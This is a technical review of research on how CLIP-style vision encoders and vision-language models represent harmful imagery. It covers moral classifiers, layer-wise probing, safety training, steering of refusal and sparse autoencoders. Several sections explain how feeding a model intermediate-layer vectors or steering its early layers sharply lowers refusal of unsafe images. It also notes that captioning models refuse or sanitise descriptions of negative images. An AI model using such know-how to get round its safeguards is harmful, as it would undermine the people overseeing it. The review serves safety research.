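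The researchers used the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), a set of 2,941 photographs published by Crone and colleagues in 2018. To build it, Crone and colleagues had 476 participants, most in the United States, search Wikimedia Commons and Flickr for pictures of moral concepts such as harm, exploitation and discrimination. They added 362 pictures of their own and removed images with watermarks or logos and anything that was not a photograph. Another 2,716 people then rated the images on measures that included a five-point scale from blameworthy to praiseworthy.

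Schramowski and colleagues counted the 962 images with an average rating below 2.5 as inappropriate and used the 712 rated above 3.5 as counterexamples. They tested each model by ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the images into ten parts, training on nine (about 1,506 images), testing on the tenth, and repeating until each part had served as the test set. A classifier that labeled every image inappropriate would be right 57% of the time.

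| Encoder | Pre-training | Read-out | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | ImageNet-1k, class labels | Linear probe | 78.4 ± 1.8 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet-1k, class labels | Fine-tuning | 80.8 ± 3.0 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet-21k, class labels | Linear probe | 82.1 ± 1.9 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet-21k, class labels | Fine-tuning | 85.0 ± 2.0 |
| ResNet50 | CLIP, web captions | Prompt tuning | 90.6 ± 1.8 |
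| ViT-B/32 | CLIP, web captions | Prompt tuning | 94.5 ± 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP, web captions | Prompt tuning | 96.3 ± 1.1 |

ResNet50 is a convolutional network, and the two ViTs are vision transformers with patches of 32 × 32 and 16 × 16 pixels. Fine-tuning on moral labels changed all the weights of the ImageNet models, while the CLIP encoders stayed frozen. The ImageNet models still performed worse than CLIP's ResNet50.

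CLIP did fairly well before it was given any moral labels. The researchers compared each image vector with the text vectors for "This image is about something positive" and "This image is about something negative". This was about as accurate as linear probes trained on ImageNet features using the whole SMID training set. With 60 training images, the CLIP vision transformers passed 90% accuracy. The researchers also plotted the image vectors along their main axes of variation, without using the labels. The second axis roughly separated morally negative images from positive ones in CLIP ViT-B/16, but the researchers saw no clear separation in the ImageNet ResNet50.

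These results are good evidence that something close to moral disapproval is linearly decodable from CLIP's image vectors. The test was easy, though, because it left out the 1,267 images with middling ratings, 43% of the database. *Visual moral inference and communication* (Zhu, Ramezani and Xu, 2025) included them. Its regularised linear regression on CLIP ViT-B/32 vectors explained 67% of the variance in the average moral ratings of held-out images ($R^2 = 0.67$). Converting the images to greyscale lowered $R^2$ to 0.62, so only a small part of the signal depended on colour.

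Zhu and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings from machine-written captions of the same images, but their best caption-based model reached only 0.45. A caption-trained encoder evidently retains morally relevant detail that a short caption leaves out. Zhu and colleagues did not test an encoder trained without captions, so their results can't show whether language supervision is the reason the encoder retains that detail.

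The SMID labels also measure more than harm. "Positive" and "negative" worked better as text labels than "moral" and "immoral", which suggests that CLIP's vectors may track how pleasant a scene is. In *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary machine vision systems predict with considerable accuracy how people feel about images, although no one built them to do so.

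Schramowski and colleagues' own results with Q16 support the same conclusion. A stricter version flagged 40,501 of about 1.33 million images in ImageNet. The three largest groups were gas masks (797), guillotines (783) and revolvers (725), but it also flagged 554 ticks and 397 spiders. In OpenImages, another large collection, it flagged 43,395 of 1.74 million images, including real wounds and corpses but also people in zombie make-up. It also found abusive pictures that an earlier manual survey had missed. But because the classifier flags spiders and zombie costumes along with torture, it must be responding at least partly to unpleasantness or to the look of injury.

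### What changed along with the captions

Schramowski and colleagues attribute CLIP's advantage to language supervision. The first and last rows of their table differ by 17.9 percentage points, but only one of the three steps between them introduces captions. Moving from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k, both with class labels, accounts for 3.7 points. Switching to CLIP with a ResNet50, the step that introduces captions, adds 8.5, and replacing the ResNet50 with a ViT-B/16 adds the remaining 5.7.

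That step also increases the amount of data. ImageNet-1k has about 1.3 million images, ImageNet-21k has about 14 million, and CLIP's training set has 400 million image-caption pairs. If accuracy kept rising by 3.7 points for every elevenfold increase in images, class-label training on 400 million images would reach about 87%, three or four points below CLIP's ResNet50. The quantity of data could therefore plausibly explain more than half of the 8.5 points. This estimate is rough, because it extrapolates from two data points and ImageNet-21k also has more detailed labels than ImageNet-1k.

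CLIP's training images also differ in content from ImageNet's, which are organised around animals and objects. CLIP's developers collected images from the web with little control over what they showed, so the dataset must have included many more fights, riots and injuries. An encoder trained on the same images without captions might also have learned to represent such scenes.

The read-out method matters less than it may seem. In the version of prompt tuning that Schramowski and colleagues used, training adjusts two vectors, $z_-$ for inappropriate images and $z_+$ for the rest, and the classifier compares their cosine similarities with the image vector. If hats mark vectors scaled to length one, the log-odds are

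$$\log\frac{p(\text{inappropriate})}{p(\text{other})} = \hat v \cdot \hat z_- - \hat v \cdot \hat z_+ = \hat v \cdot (\hat z_- - \hat z_+).$$

This is a linear probe with weights $\hat z_- - \hat z_+$ and no offset. It is less flexible than the probes on the ImageNet models, so extra flexibility cannot explain CLIP's lead. It did have a better starting point, because $z_-$ and $z_+$ were initialised as the vectors of sensible sentences. The ImageNet probes learned 2,048 weights from about 1,500 images, which makes overfitting likely unless the training penalises large weights. A fair comparison would use the same regularised probe on every encoder.

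### Encoders trained on the same images

Better-controlled experiments have since compared caption training with image-only training, though for properties other than harm. One of them shows that comparisons of off-the-shelf models can be misleading. In *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024) predicted how beautiful people found 900 images by linear regression on the activations of many frozen networks. They scored each network by the share of variance in the ratings it explained, excluding variance due to noise. OpenAI's CLIP models scored between 80.5% and 87%, and the best image-only model scored 74.6%.

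The researchers then compared models with the same architecture and the same 15 million training images. Most of the apparent advantage of captions disappeared: averaged over three model sizes, CLIP-style training scored 1.0 point higher than image-only training, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 4.1. Captions did help when one model combined both kinds of training, scoring 6.7 points higher than image-only training. Judging beauty is an evaluation, like moral disapproval, so the same problem could have affected SMID and Q16. But beauty is a different property, and people rarely need to know what an event means to find a landscape beautiful.

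In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO encoders from scratch on the same 10 million web images, with the same architecture and number of passes through the data. On ImageNet, linear probes scored 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO. CLIP was better on car models (74.7% against 54.1%) and bird species (52.3% against 43.0%), but slightly worse on flowers (78.7% against 80.7%).

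They also searched for pairs of images that one encoder placed close together and the other far apart. CLIP tended to group images that showed the same kind of object or the same written words, even in different styles. DINO tended to group images with similar colours and styles. This suggests that captions should help an encoder give similar vectors to a photograph and a cartoon of a lynching, and distinguish a real weapon from a similar-looking toy if captions usually name the difference. Both predictions are uncertain because they are based on results on cars and birds.

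Training the vision encoder on captions helped a VLM most with questions that required reading text in images. The VLM answered 47.5% of these questions correctly with CLIP as its encoder and 40.0% with DINO, which is trained without captions. The two versions scored almost the same on general questions. For detecting harmful content, this difference matters most when slurs or threats are written on signs, clothing or memes.

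Even for reading text in images, larger training runs weaken the case that captions are necessary. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and an image-only model, Web-DINO, on the same two billion web images, then connected each frozen encoder to a language model. CLIP stopped improving at about three billion parameters, but Web-DINO kept improving and, from five billion parameters, had the higher average across 16 visual question-answering benchmarks. As training went on, Web-DINO's features also became more similar in structure to those of language models, although the only text it saw was in the images.

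Public image-only encoders have caught up on standard classification tests as well. *DINOv2* (2023) reports that linear probes on its features did better than the best caption-trained model on a set of difficult photographs, but worse on sketches and other artistic renditions. *DINOv3* (2025) reports gains over DINOv2 of 10 points on renditions and 6 on sketches, and results comparable with caption-trained encoders such as SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. This improvement is relevant because a dedicated harm feature would have to work on drawings as well as photographs, but all these tests involve naming ordinary objects.

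*Pretraining Objective Shapes Cross-Category Generalization in Affective Image Prediction* compares encoders on a task closer to harm, using their frozen features to predict emotional responses to images, measured as how pleasant and how arousing people find them. CLIP's vision transformer generalised to unfamiliar kinds of image substantially better than one trained on ImageNet-21k labels, and its lead grew when the researchers held out whole semantic categories. The two encoders shared an architecture but, as in Q16, were trained on different data.

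No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to make a controlled comparison of caption-trained and image-only encoders on unsafe, hateful or violent images. Captions probably make some harm-related features easier to learn, especially those for written words and for named objects that look alike, but Q16 does not show that captions are necessary for harm to be decodable.

### Safety classifiers on frozen CLIP

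Developers have built many safety filters by training a small classifier on CLIP's output without changing CLIP's weights, so any visual information such a filter uses must have come from pre-training. For instance, the detector that LAION uses for "not safe for work" (NSFW) images feeds the output of a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder into a four-layer network, according to *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025). Because that network is nonlinear, its success is weaker evidence about the encoder than a linear probe's would be.

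The same paper classifies images as safe or unsafe by comparing them with stored examples. The original CLIP was the most accurate of the tested models on safe images, and a combination of several models was the most accurate on unsafe ones. A CLIP model fine-tuned with labels to resist adversarial attacks did significantly worse than the original, while one fine-tuned for the same purpose without labels did about as well as the original. Training on labels unrelated to safety may thus weaken distinctions learned in pre-training.

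Caption training also makes it possible to build an image classifier from text alone. *Zero-shot Visual Commonsense Immorality Prediction (2022)* describes a classifier trained on written descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour from a dataset of more than 21,000 examples. The same classifier can then take image vectors as input, because CLIP's training places the vectors of matching images and sentences close together. This doesn't work with an image-only encoder, whose vectors have no built-in correspondence with text, but a probe trained on labelled examples of the same images may still be able to separate them using that encoder's features.

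Hateful memes show the limits of the approach, because the harm often comes only from the combination of picture and words. *Improving Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Exploiting LMM-Generated Knowledge* (2025) describes several detectors that keep both of CLIP's encoders frozen but train extra layers to adapt and combine their outputs. According to *GatedCLIP* (2026), the extra layers help because CLIP's vectors encode general features of web content and nothing specific to hate.

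High scores from such systems can also be weak evidence of what the vision encoder represents. Guan, Arosemena and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms*, report an AUC of 0.99 for a CLIP-based detector of harmful image-text pairs. The detector receives both image and text, so we can't tell from this result how much the image vectors contributed.

Researchers now also use Q16 as a measurement tool. The evaluation of *Safe-CLIP*, for example, uses Q16 and a nudity detector together to count unsafe images from an image generator. If CLIP represents some kind of harm poorly, a count that relies on Q16 will tend to miss it.

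### Filtering the pre-training data

Developers often remove unsafe images from a web collection before training on it. If an encoder learns about harm from harmful pictures and their captions, this filtering could weaken the features that a VLM later needs to recognise such pictures.

Even a strict filter would leave many harmful images in the training data. If 1% of two billion images are violent and a filter catches 90% of them, two million violent images remain, more than all the images in ImageNet-1k. A filter built on CLIP removes the images whose harm is easiest to detect from CLIP's vectors and leaves more of the unusual ones, such as drawings or poorly lit scenes. An encoder trained on the filtered data would have fewer typical examples of violence to learn from.

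Filters also remove more than they are meant to. Schramowski and colleagues mention that the developers of GLIDE, an image generator, used CLIP to filter out violent objects as well as people and faces. An encoder trained on data filtered this way would have little chance to learn what people do to each other, which it would need to know to recognise an assault. Schramowski and colleagues also cite a similar problem in text-only data, where Dodge and colleagues found that filtering C4, a large web corpus, had removed text from and about minorities.

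Fan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on how the frequency of a concept in training data affects an encoder. They varied the share of training images that contained writing and trained three two-billion-parameter Web-DINO models, each on two billion image presentations, repeating images where the filtered set was smaller.

| Training images | Share of collection kept | Text and chart questions (%) | General questions (%) |
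|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 26.8 | 72.8 |
| Images with any text | 50.3% | 33.2 | 73.0 |
| Charts, tables and documents | 1.3% | 40.4 | 70.7 |

A CLIP model of the same size, trained on the full collection with captions, scored 36.1% on the text and chart questions. Training on more images that contain writing therefore improved the image-only encoder by more than captions did. If the same is true of harmful content, the proportion of violent or hateful images in the training data could matter as much as whether the images have captions.

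The last column is relevant to the opposite worry, that an encoder can't recognise what a filter has removed. Discarding 98.7% of the collection, including most ordinary scenes, lowered the score on general questions by only 2.1 points. The language model can answer some of those questions without a good representation of the image, so the encoder may have lost more than this small drop reflects. Still, an encoder can evidently represent kinds of picture that were rare in its training.

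Q16's baselines suggest the same about harm. ImageNet contains few violent scenes and has no class for violence, yet a linear probe on a network trained only on ImageNet-1k reached 78.4% on SMID, compared with 57% for always giving the same answer. Filtering is therefore more likely to make harm harder to decode than to make it impossible to decode, because a probe can still use features for weapons, fire or frightened faces that the encoder learned from harmless pictures. Decoding would presumably suffer most for things that rarely appear in harmless pictures, such as obscure hate symbols.

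Harmful images can also stay in a dataset while their captions omit the harm. Some newer datasets use captions written by a model instead of text from the web. *MoralCLIP* (2025) reports that most captioning models refuse to describe morally negative images or produce sanitised descriptions of them. Zhu and colleagues also found that Google's captioning service would not caption some sensitive SMID images. Training on such captions would not reward an encoder for representing the harm they omit.

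### Separating captions from data

To find out what captions contribute, researchers would have to train encoders with the same architecture on the same number of images and vary only the text and the harmful content:

| Encoder | Images | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| A | Unfiltered | Original captions |
| B | Unfiltered | Captions with harm-related words replaced by neutral ones |
| C | Unfiltered | One object name per image, taken from its caption |
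| D | Unfiltered | None |
| E | Harmful images replaced by safe ones | Original captions |
| F | Harmful images replaced by safe ones | None |

In B, "a man threatens a cashier with a gun" might become "a man faces a cashier". The difference between A and B would measure the effect of words for harm, separately from everything else an encoder learns from captions. Comparing A with D would measure the total effect of captions, and comparing A with C would measure the advantage of full captions over class labels. Comparing A with E would show how much a caption-trained encoder loses from filtering, and comparing D with F would show the same for an image-only encoder.

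Each encoder would need the same regularised linear probe on vectors of the same size. The test images should include safe images that are hard to tell from harmful ones, and the researchers should hold out both image sources and harm categories. If language supervision explains Q16's results, A should do clearly better than B and D. If the content of the images explains them, D should come close to A, and F should do much worse than D.

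Part of this experiment needs no new pre-training, because the matched encoders from Liu and colleagues and from Fan and colleagues already provide versions of A and D. Probing them on UnsafeBench would give a first answer. The other encoders would have to be trained from scratch, but this is feasible at a small scale. Liu and colleagues trained their encoders on 10 million images in three days with four GPUs.

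## Harmful content inside the encoder, layer by layer

A vision encoder builds up its representation of an image over two or three dozen layers, but a standard VLM passes only the vectors from one layer near the end to the language model. If a distinction between harmful and benign images exists only in the encoder's middle layers, it never reaches the language model.

### Objects before relations

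The clearest layer-by-layer measurements concern physical danger rather than content that a policy would block. In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-VL-7B processes photographs of building sites. Zhou cut one worker out of each photograph and pasted the same figure back, close to an excavator in one image and well away from it in another. The two images in each of the 355 pairs differ in little except the worker's position, so a probe can't succeed by detecting where an image came from. Zhou also kept both images of a pair in the same data split, so the probe couldn't rely on having been trained on the same scene.

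| Property | Where Zhou's probes read it | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A worker is present | Encoder, from about layer 8 of 32 | above 0.95 |
| An excavator is present | Encoder, layer 27 | 0.999 |
| The worker is near the excavator | Encoder, best layer | about 0.70 |
| The worker is near the excavator | Language model, layer 21 of 28 | 0.82 |

Probes can detect the worker within the first third of the encoder, but the dangerous relation remains hard to decode throughout the encoder and becomes easier to decode only in the language model. Two details of the method may exaggerate this contrast. The object probes used a separate set of photographs, in which the pictures of workers alone came from a different dataset than the others, so the probes could have relied partly on differences between the datasets. For the relation, Zhou averaged the vectors of all patches, which discards much of the information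 about where things are.

The same order could hold for harmful content. A pistol can lie on a table or be pointed at a cashier, and only its relation to the cashier makes the second scene a threat. An encoder might then represent the pistol early, while the language model might have to infer much of the threat. No one appears to have tested this with matched images of policy violations.

### When the language model receives an earlier layer

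Older work on how safety varies with encoder depth reveals little about harmful images. In *Layer-wise Alignment* (2025, first released in 2024), Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues tested three VLMs: LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision. LLaVA-1.5 combines a 24-layer CLIP encoder with a language model trained to use vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer. The researchers gave the language model vectors from other layers instead and counted harmful answers with Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe text. The models gave more harmful answers with vectors from some intermediate layers than with those from the usual layer.

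Bachu and colleagues describe this as an uneven distribution of harmful information across the encoder's layers. However, all their test images were harmless, so the encoder had no harmful content to represent. The harm was in the written requests, which the encoder never receives. The experiment therefore measured how reliably the language model refused harmful text when the accompanying image vectors were unfamiliar.

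The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5 before and after the researchers' proposed safety training. The first three numeric columns show the percentage of harmful answers on three sets of requests, and the last shows accuracy on ordinary questions about images.

| Encoder layers | Custom requests | Red-team requests | AdvBench requests | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 75.4 → 45.2 | 53.8 → 18.4 | 83.3 → 67.9 | 24.8 → 24.9 |
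| 9–16 | 70.0 → 47.5 | 49.3 → 9.6 | 53.5 → 37.8 | 47.3 → 46.5 |
| 17–24 | 48.5 → 21.3 | 48.6 → 3.5 | 51.2 → 21.6 | 74.1 → 73.3 |

The last column supports Bachu and colleagues' explanation that vectors from earlier layers are unlike those the language model was trained on. LLaVA-1.5 answered only a quarter of ordinary questions correctly with vectors from the first eight layers, compared with three quarters for the last eight. The high rates of harmful answers in early layers are also somewhat misleading, because Llama Guard flags even an answer that only agrees to help. The researchers give an example of an early-layer answer that contains no instructions.

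Their remedy, layer-wise PPO, adapts proximal policy optimisation, a standard method of reinforcement learning. A reward model trained on human preferences scores each answer $y$ to a request $q$, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

$$R = r(q, y) - \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the language model in training and $\pi_0$ is the same model before this training. The second term penalises drift away from $\pi_0$, with a weight of $\eta$. PPO also limits how far a single update can change the probability of an answer. The layer-wise version differs in one respect: the language model trains on projected vectors from a chosen intermediate layer instead of the usual one.

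Harmful answers became less frequent in all nine comparisons, with little change in accuracy on ordinary questions. The researchers froze the encoder and projector, so only the language model changed. It learned to respond more safely to harmful text next to unfamiliar visual input. Some of the improvement may come from confusion, since in two of the four examples that Bachu and colleagues print, the trained model replies that it isn't sure what the user is asking.

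### Where harmful and safe images separate

Karamat and colleagues ran 100 safe images and 100 images that were themselves harmful through Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL2.5-4B, and measured the angular separation between the two groups at every layer. In Qwen3-VL's encoder, separation rose and fell with depth, and two regions stood out, around layers 7–10 and 18–22. InternVL2.5 showed a broadly similar pattern, though at different layers. In both language models, separation was strongest in the early layers and then generally declined.

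The early region is the less certain of the two. In InternVL2.5's encoder, $\Delta_{UU}$, which compares mixed pairs with pairs of unsafe images, starts negative and moves towards positive with depth. The researchers describe a similar pattern in Qwen3-VL. Any layer where $\Delta_{UU}$ is still negative fails their criterion, even if the averages of the two groups are far apart.

For layer 20, Karamat and colleagues plotted each image's position along the direction from the safe average to the unsafe average, and the groups overlapped little. Such a plot can look convincing even when there is nothing to find. Suppose that activations had 1,000 independent entries, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the researchers assigned the labels at random. With 100 images per group, the distance between the two averages would still be about

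$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 1000}{100}} \approx 4.5,$$

and the same images would fall into two well-separated groups along that direction. Real activations vary along far fewer independent directions, so chance would produce a smaller gap. Plotting images that played no part in computing the direction would remove the problem, and the researchers list held-out tests among the work still to do.

The study does not specify whether the hard safe images from UnsafeBench or the clean captioned ones defined the direction. If the clean ones did, the direction may partly reflect differences between the two datasets rather than harmfulness.

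The plot also refers to the encoder's CLS token, an extra vector that CLIP places beside the patch vectors to summarise the image. Qwen3-VL's encoder appears to have no CLS token. The Qwen Team based the encoder on SigLIP 2, and SigLIP encoders summarise an image with a separate attention layer after the last block. If the researchers' code took the first vector in the sequence, their "CLS" activations belong to the patch in the top left corner. That vector can still contain information about the whole image, because attention mixes the patches, but it isn't trained to summarise the image.

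### Does steering the early layers control refusal?

Karamat and colleagues report that steering the early region moved the refusal rate for unsafe images between 6% and 96%. They conclude that steering early vision layers can strongly increase or decrease refusal. They steer by multiplying each vector's component along the unsafe-minus-safe direction by $1 + \alpha$. The table shows the results of applying this to all visual tokens in layers 7–10. The gap is the refusal rate for unsafe images minus the rate for safe ones.

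| $\alpha$ | Component multiplied by | Unsafe images refused (%) | Safe images refused (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| 2 | 3 | 70 | 44 | 26 |
| 1 | 2 | 94 | 60 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 84 | 24 | 60 |
| 0 | 1 | 84 | 32 | 52 |
| −2 | −1 | 82 | 30 | 52 |
| −4 | −3 | 96 | 88 | 8 |

If the component represented harm and the model used it to refuse, strengthening it should make refusal more likely and reversing it should make refusal less likely. Doubling it fits this prediction, although it also nearly doubles refusals of safe images. But multiplying it by 5 almost eliminates refusal, and multiplying it by −3, which should make unsafe images look safe, produces the most refusals.

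Nearly every large change in refusal also affected safe images, whose refusal rate ranged from 8% to 88%. The gap has to shrink when both rates approach 0% or 100%, so the extreme rows alone don't prove that the model lost the distinction. But at $\alpha = 2$, the gap is half its original size even though the rates, 70% and 44%, are far from both limits. The model became worse at telling the two groups apart, which a general shift towards more or less refusal would not explain.

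Reversing the component, with $\alpha = -2$, left both rates within two points of the baseline. The model may still rely on the component's sign, because the reversals could have cancelled each other out. A transformer layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, so most of a vector passes unchanged from one layer to the next. If the researchers reversed the component in each of layers 7 to 10, every second reversal would largely undo the one before, and the component would leave layer 10 roughly as it had entered layer 7.

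Repetition would also make the strongest settings far stronger than they look. If a vector has a component of 1 along the direction and a length of 10 perpendicular to it, multiplying the component by 5 once makes it 5, which is still smaller than the rest of the vector. Four multiplications make it 625, assuming the direction is the same in all four layers and the layers themselves add nothing. The true factor would be smaller, but the component could still be much larger than the rest of the vector. The later layers would then receive similar vectors for many different images, and the model would refuse safe and unsafe ones at similar rates. The observed rates of 6% and 8% for $\alpha = 4$, and of 96% and 88% for $\alpha = -4$, are consistent with this explanation.

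The scaling experiments provide better evidence of general disruption. In them, Karamat and colleagues multiplied whole vectors by a constant, which changes their length but not their direction and uses no information about harm.

| Layers | Factor | Unsafe images refused (%) | UnsafeBench safe images refused (%) | Ordinary captioned images refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 72 | 26 | 0 |
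| Vision 7–10 | 0.85 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Vision 7–10 | 1.15 | 72 | 23 | 9 |
| Vision 18–22 | 0.85 | 79 | 43 | 16 |
| Vision 18–22 | 1.15 | 96 | 91 | 8 |

Shrinking the early vectors by 15% made the model refuse every ordinary captioned image, none of which it had refused before. This change has no connection to harm, yet it raised refusal more than any steering did. The model seems to refuse when its visual input becomes strange enough, so a rise in refusal after steering is weak evidence that the direction represents harm.

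A fall in refusal is harder to explain this way, because scaling the encoder's layers never brought the refusal rate for unsafe images below its baseline. The drop to 6% could mean that the direction has some special role, or that steering destroyed the visual details that had prompted the model to refuse. The second explanation would also account for the drop from 32% to 8% on safe images. Steering along random directions with the same variance would help decide between the two, but Karamat and colleagues report no such control.

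Their check for general damage is also inconclusive. Accuracy on 100 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at 44% under scaling, but MMLU questions are text-only, so the model answers them without using the encoder. Asking the model to describe the images after each intervention would be a more useful check.

Small differences in these results mean little. The scaling and steering experiments both include a baseline without intervention, yet the model refused 72% of unsafe images in one and 84% in the other. All the steering percentages are even numbers, as they would be with 50 images per group. If that was the group size, the apparent improvement at $\alpha = 0.5$, where refusals of safe images fall from 32% to 24%, is a difference of four images.

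The late layers may be less inert than Karamat and colleagues conclude. When they steered all visual tokens in layers 18–20, refusal of unsafe images stayed between 80% and 84%, but refusal of safe images rose from 20% at $\alpha = -4$ to 66% at $\alpha = 4$, mostly increasing with $\alpha$ in between. A harmfulness direction should have roughly this effect on safe images that resemble harmful ones, but reversing it should also have lowered refusal of unsafe images, and it did not. When they scaled up the late layers, the model refused 91% of UnsafeBench's safe images but only 8% of everyday photographs. This also suggests that it still distinguished images that resemble harmful content from ordinary ones, or at least one dataset from the other.

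Qwen3-VL's extra routes from the encoder to the language model could also explain why late steering had less effect on unsafe images. Steering at layer 18 cannot change what has already left the encoder from earlier layers, whereas steering at layer 7 affects everything after it. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses the older Qwen2.5-VL because these routes make it hard to tell what each layer contributes.

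Steering only the supposed CLS token and the first ten patch tokens changed almost nothing in either region. Karamat and colleagues infer that the effect is spread across the visual tokens. But if the encoder has no CLS token, they altered eleven patches in one corner of the picture, and the effect would likely be small wherever the model stores information about harm.

The experiments show that changing Qwen3-VL's early visual vectors can greatly change refusal. They do not show that the early layers contain a harm feature that the model uses, because the changes were not selective. For InternVL2.5, the study measured only separation, not effects on refusal.

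### Neurons for people, symbols and body parts

An encoder may have units for particular harmful things even if it has no direction for harm in general. In 2021, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, by Goh, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, reported units of this kind in CLIP, describing single neurons that respond to one subject in many forms. The best-known responds to photographs of spiders, the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to Adolf Hitler's face and Nazi symbols, but also to German food.

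The Hitler neuron shows that a hate symbol can strongly activate a single unit across different kinds of images. But the neuron also responds to food, which suggests that it tracks a topic rather than whether an image is hateful. A museum's photograph of a Nazi banner would presumably activate it as much as a propaganda poster.

*Multimodal datasets* (2021), a critical study of web image collections, examined another neuron in a CLIP network. The images from two large datasets that activated it most strongly were largely sexual, and an artificial image optimised to activate it contained phallic shapes. This neuron is the closest thing to a harm-related unit in the published work on CLIP's image encoder, but it covers only sexual content. The strongest activations also don't show how often the neuron responds weakly to harmless pictures, such as medical drawings or statues.

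Some evidence suggests that different parts of CLIP's text encoder handle different kinds of harm. *AEIOU* (2024) examined the encoder's attention heads, which move information between positions in the input. One head separated violent and hateful prompts from harmless ones but did not separate sexual prompts from them. The image encoder may be organised differently.

### What sparse autoencoders find

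Sparse autoencoders can reveal features that no single neuron represents cleanly. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained them on every layer of a CLIP ViT-B/32 encoder and found features for concrete attributes such as blond hair, land and water backgrounds, and writing in an image.

To measure what a feature does, the researchers set it to a high value and recorded how this changed which of about 5,000 words CLIP matched best to the image. One feature shifted almost all the probability to "dragon". Of 12,000 features tested in one late layer, 1,322 mainly affected one or a few concepts, and about 100 shifted all the probability to a single concept. Steering features reached about 11% of the vocabulary, while steering the same proportion of single neurons reached 1%.

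The same test could show whether a candidate harm feature is dedicated to harm. Strengthening such a feature should raise the probability of words as different as "assault", "pornography" and "swastika". If only "blood" and "wound" became more likely, the feature would represent injury. Joseph and colleagues didn't look for harm, so the lack of a harm feature among their examples is no evidence that CLIP has none. They also trained their general-purpose autoencoders on ImageNet, and an autoencoder is unlikely to learn a feature that its training images rarely activate.

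They found that few features are active in CLIP's CLS token in the early layers, but many are active from around layers 6 and 7, halfway through the encoder. The patch vectors have hundreds of active features throughout. Much of what an image contains is therefore present in the patches before it reaches the CLS token, so a probe that uses only the CLS token could make harmful content seem to emerge later than it does.

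Single features capture relations between objects less well than the objects themselves. Zhou also trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen2.5-VL and looked for the feature that best predicted each property on new images. The best one for workers, at the projector, had an AUC of 0.86, and the best one for excavators, late in the encoder, had 0.83. The best feature for the distance between them in the language model's most informative layer reached only 0.55, barely better than guessing. A linear probe on that layer's full activations reached 0.82, so the relation was decodable without a dedicated feature. Many kinds of harm, including assault, threats and abuse, are relations between people and may be represented in the same way.

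The study of Qwen2.5-VL mentioned above met a similar problem in detecting adversarial attacks, in which an attacker makes small changes to an image to mislead the model. The study searched 32,768 sparse features for those more active on altered images than on clean ones, and a detector needed at least 128 of them to work reliably. On unfamiliar kinds of image, the detector's precision and recall mostly stayed above 90%, while the precision of a comparable method based on the raw activations fell to about 70%. A detector for harmful images could work the same way, but its success would show only that harm can be decoded from many features together.

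### Removing unsafe concepts from CLIP

The most direct search for unsafe features in CLIP's image encoder uses the model's weights instead of its activations. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, analysed the attention heads in the last four layers of a CLIP ViT-L/14. Each head has a matrix $W$ that determines what information it reads from one position and writes to another. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into simple parts:

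$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

In each part, the head reads along direction $u_i$ and writes along direction $v_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. With 64 parts per head, 16 heads per layer and four layers, there are 4,096 writing directions. The researchers used CLIP's text encoder to describe each direction in words, as a sum of a few text vectors. One direction combined several phrases for the colour red, and another combined several phrases for winter.

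They then had a language model pick out the directions related to nudity, violence and other unsafe concepts, and set their strengths to zero. If these directions carried most of CLIP's information about harm, removing them should make an unsafe caption more likely to retrieve the safe version of the image it describes. The safe image was among the first ten results for 29.3% of unsafe captions before the change and 29.5% after. When unsafe images were used to retrieve safe captions, the share rose from 38.9% to 40.4%. Safe-CLIP, which starts from a different CLIP model and uses safety labels in training, reached 46.3% and 62.3%.

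The effect is tiny, although Gentile and colleagues present it as an improvement in safety. The same method can have large effects on other tasks. Removing directions for backgrounds, to help CLIP classify birds photographed in the wrong habitat, raised accuracy on the hardest group from 47.9% to 70.6%. The contrast suggests that CLIP's information about harm is not concentrated in a few nameable directions in its last four layers. It could be spread over directions for ordinary things such as knives, skin and crowds, which a search for unsafe concepts would miss. It could also enter the vectors in earlier layers or in the feed-forward networks between the attention heads, which the study did not change.

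No published study appears to have found a single unit, direction or sparse feature in a vision encoder that responds to all of violence, sexual content and hate, in both photographs and drawings. The search has been limited, since most work on CLIP's features concerns objects, styles and backgrounds.

Findings about the public versions of CLIP may also not hold for the encoders inside VLMs, which developers often train further. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's output and applied it again after fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet. Only 19% of the original features overlapped with those active in the fine-tuned model. The autoencoder also reconstructed the new vectors less accurately than a constant guess would have.

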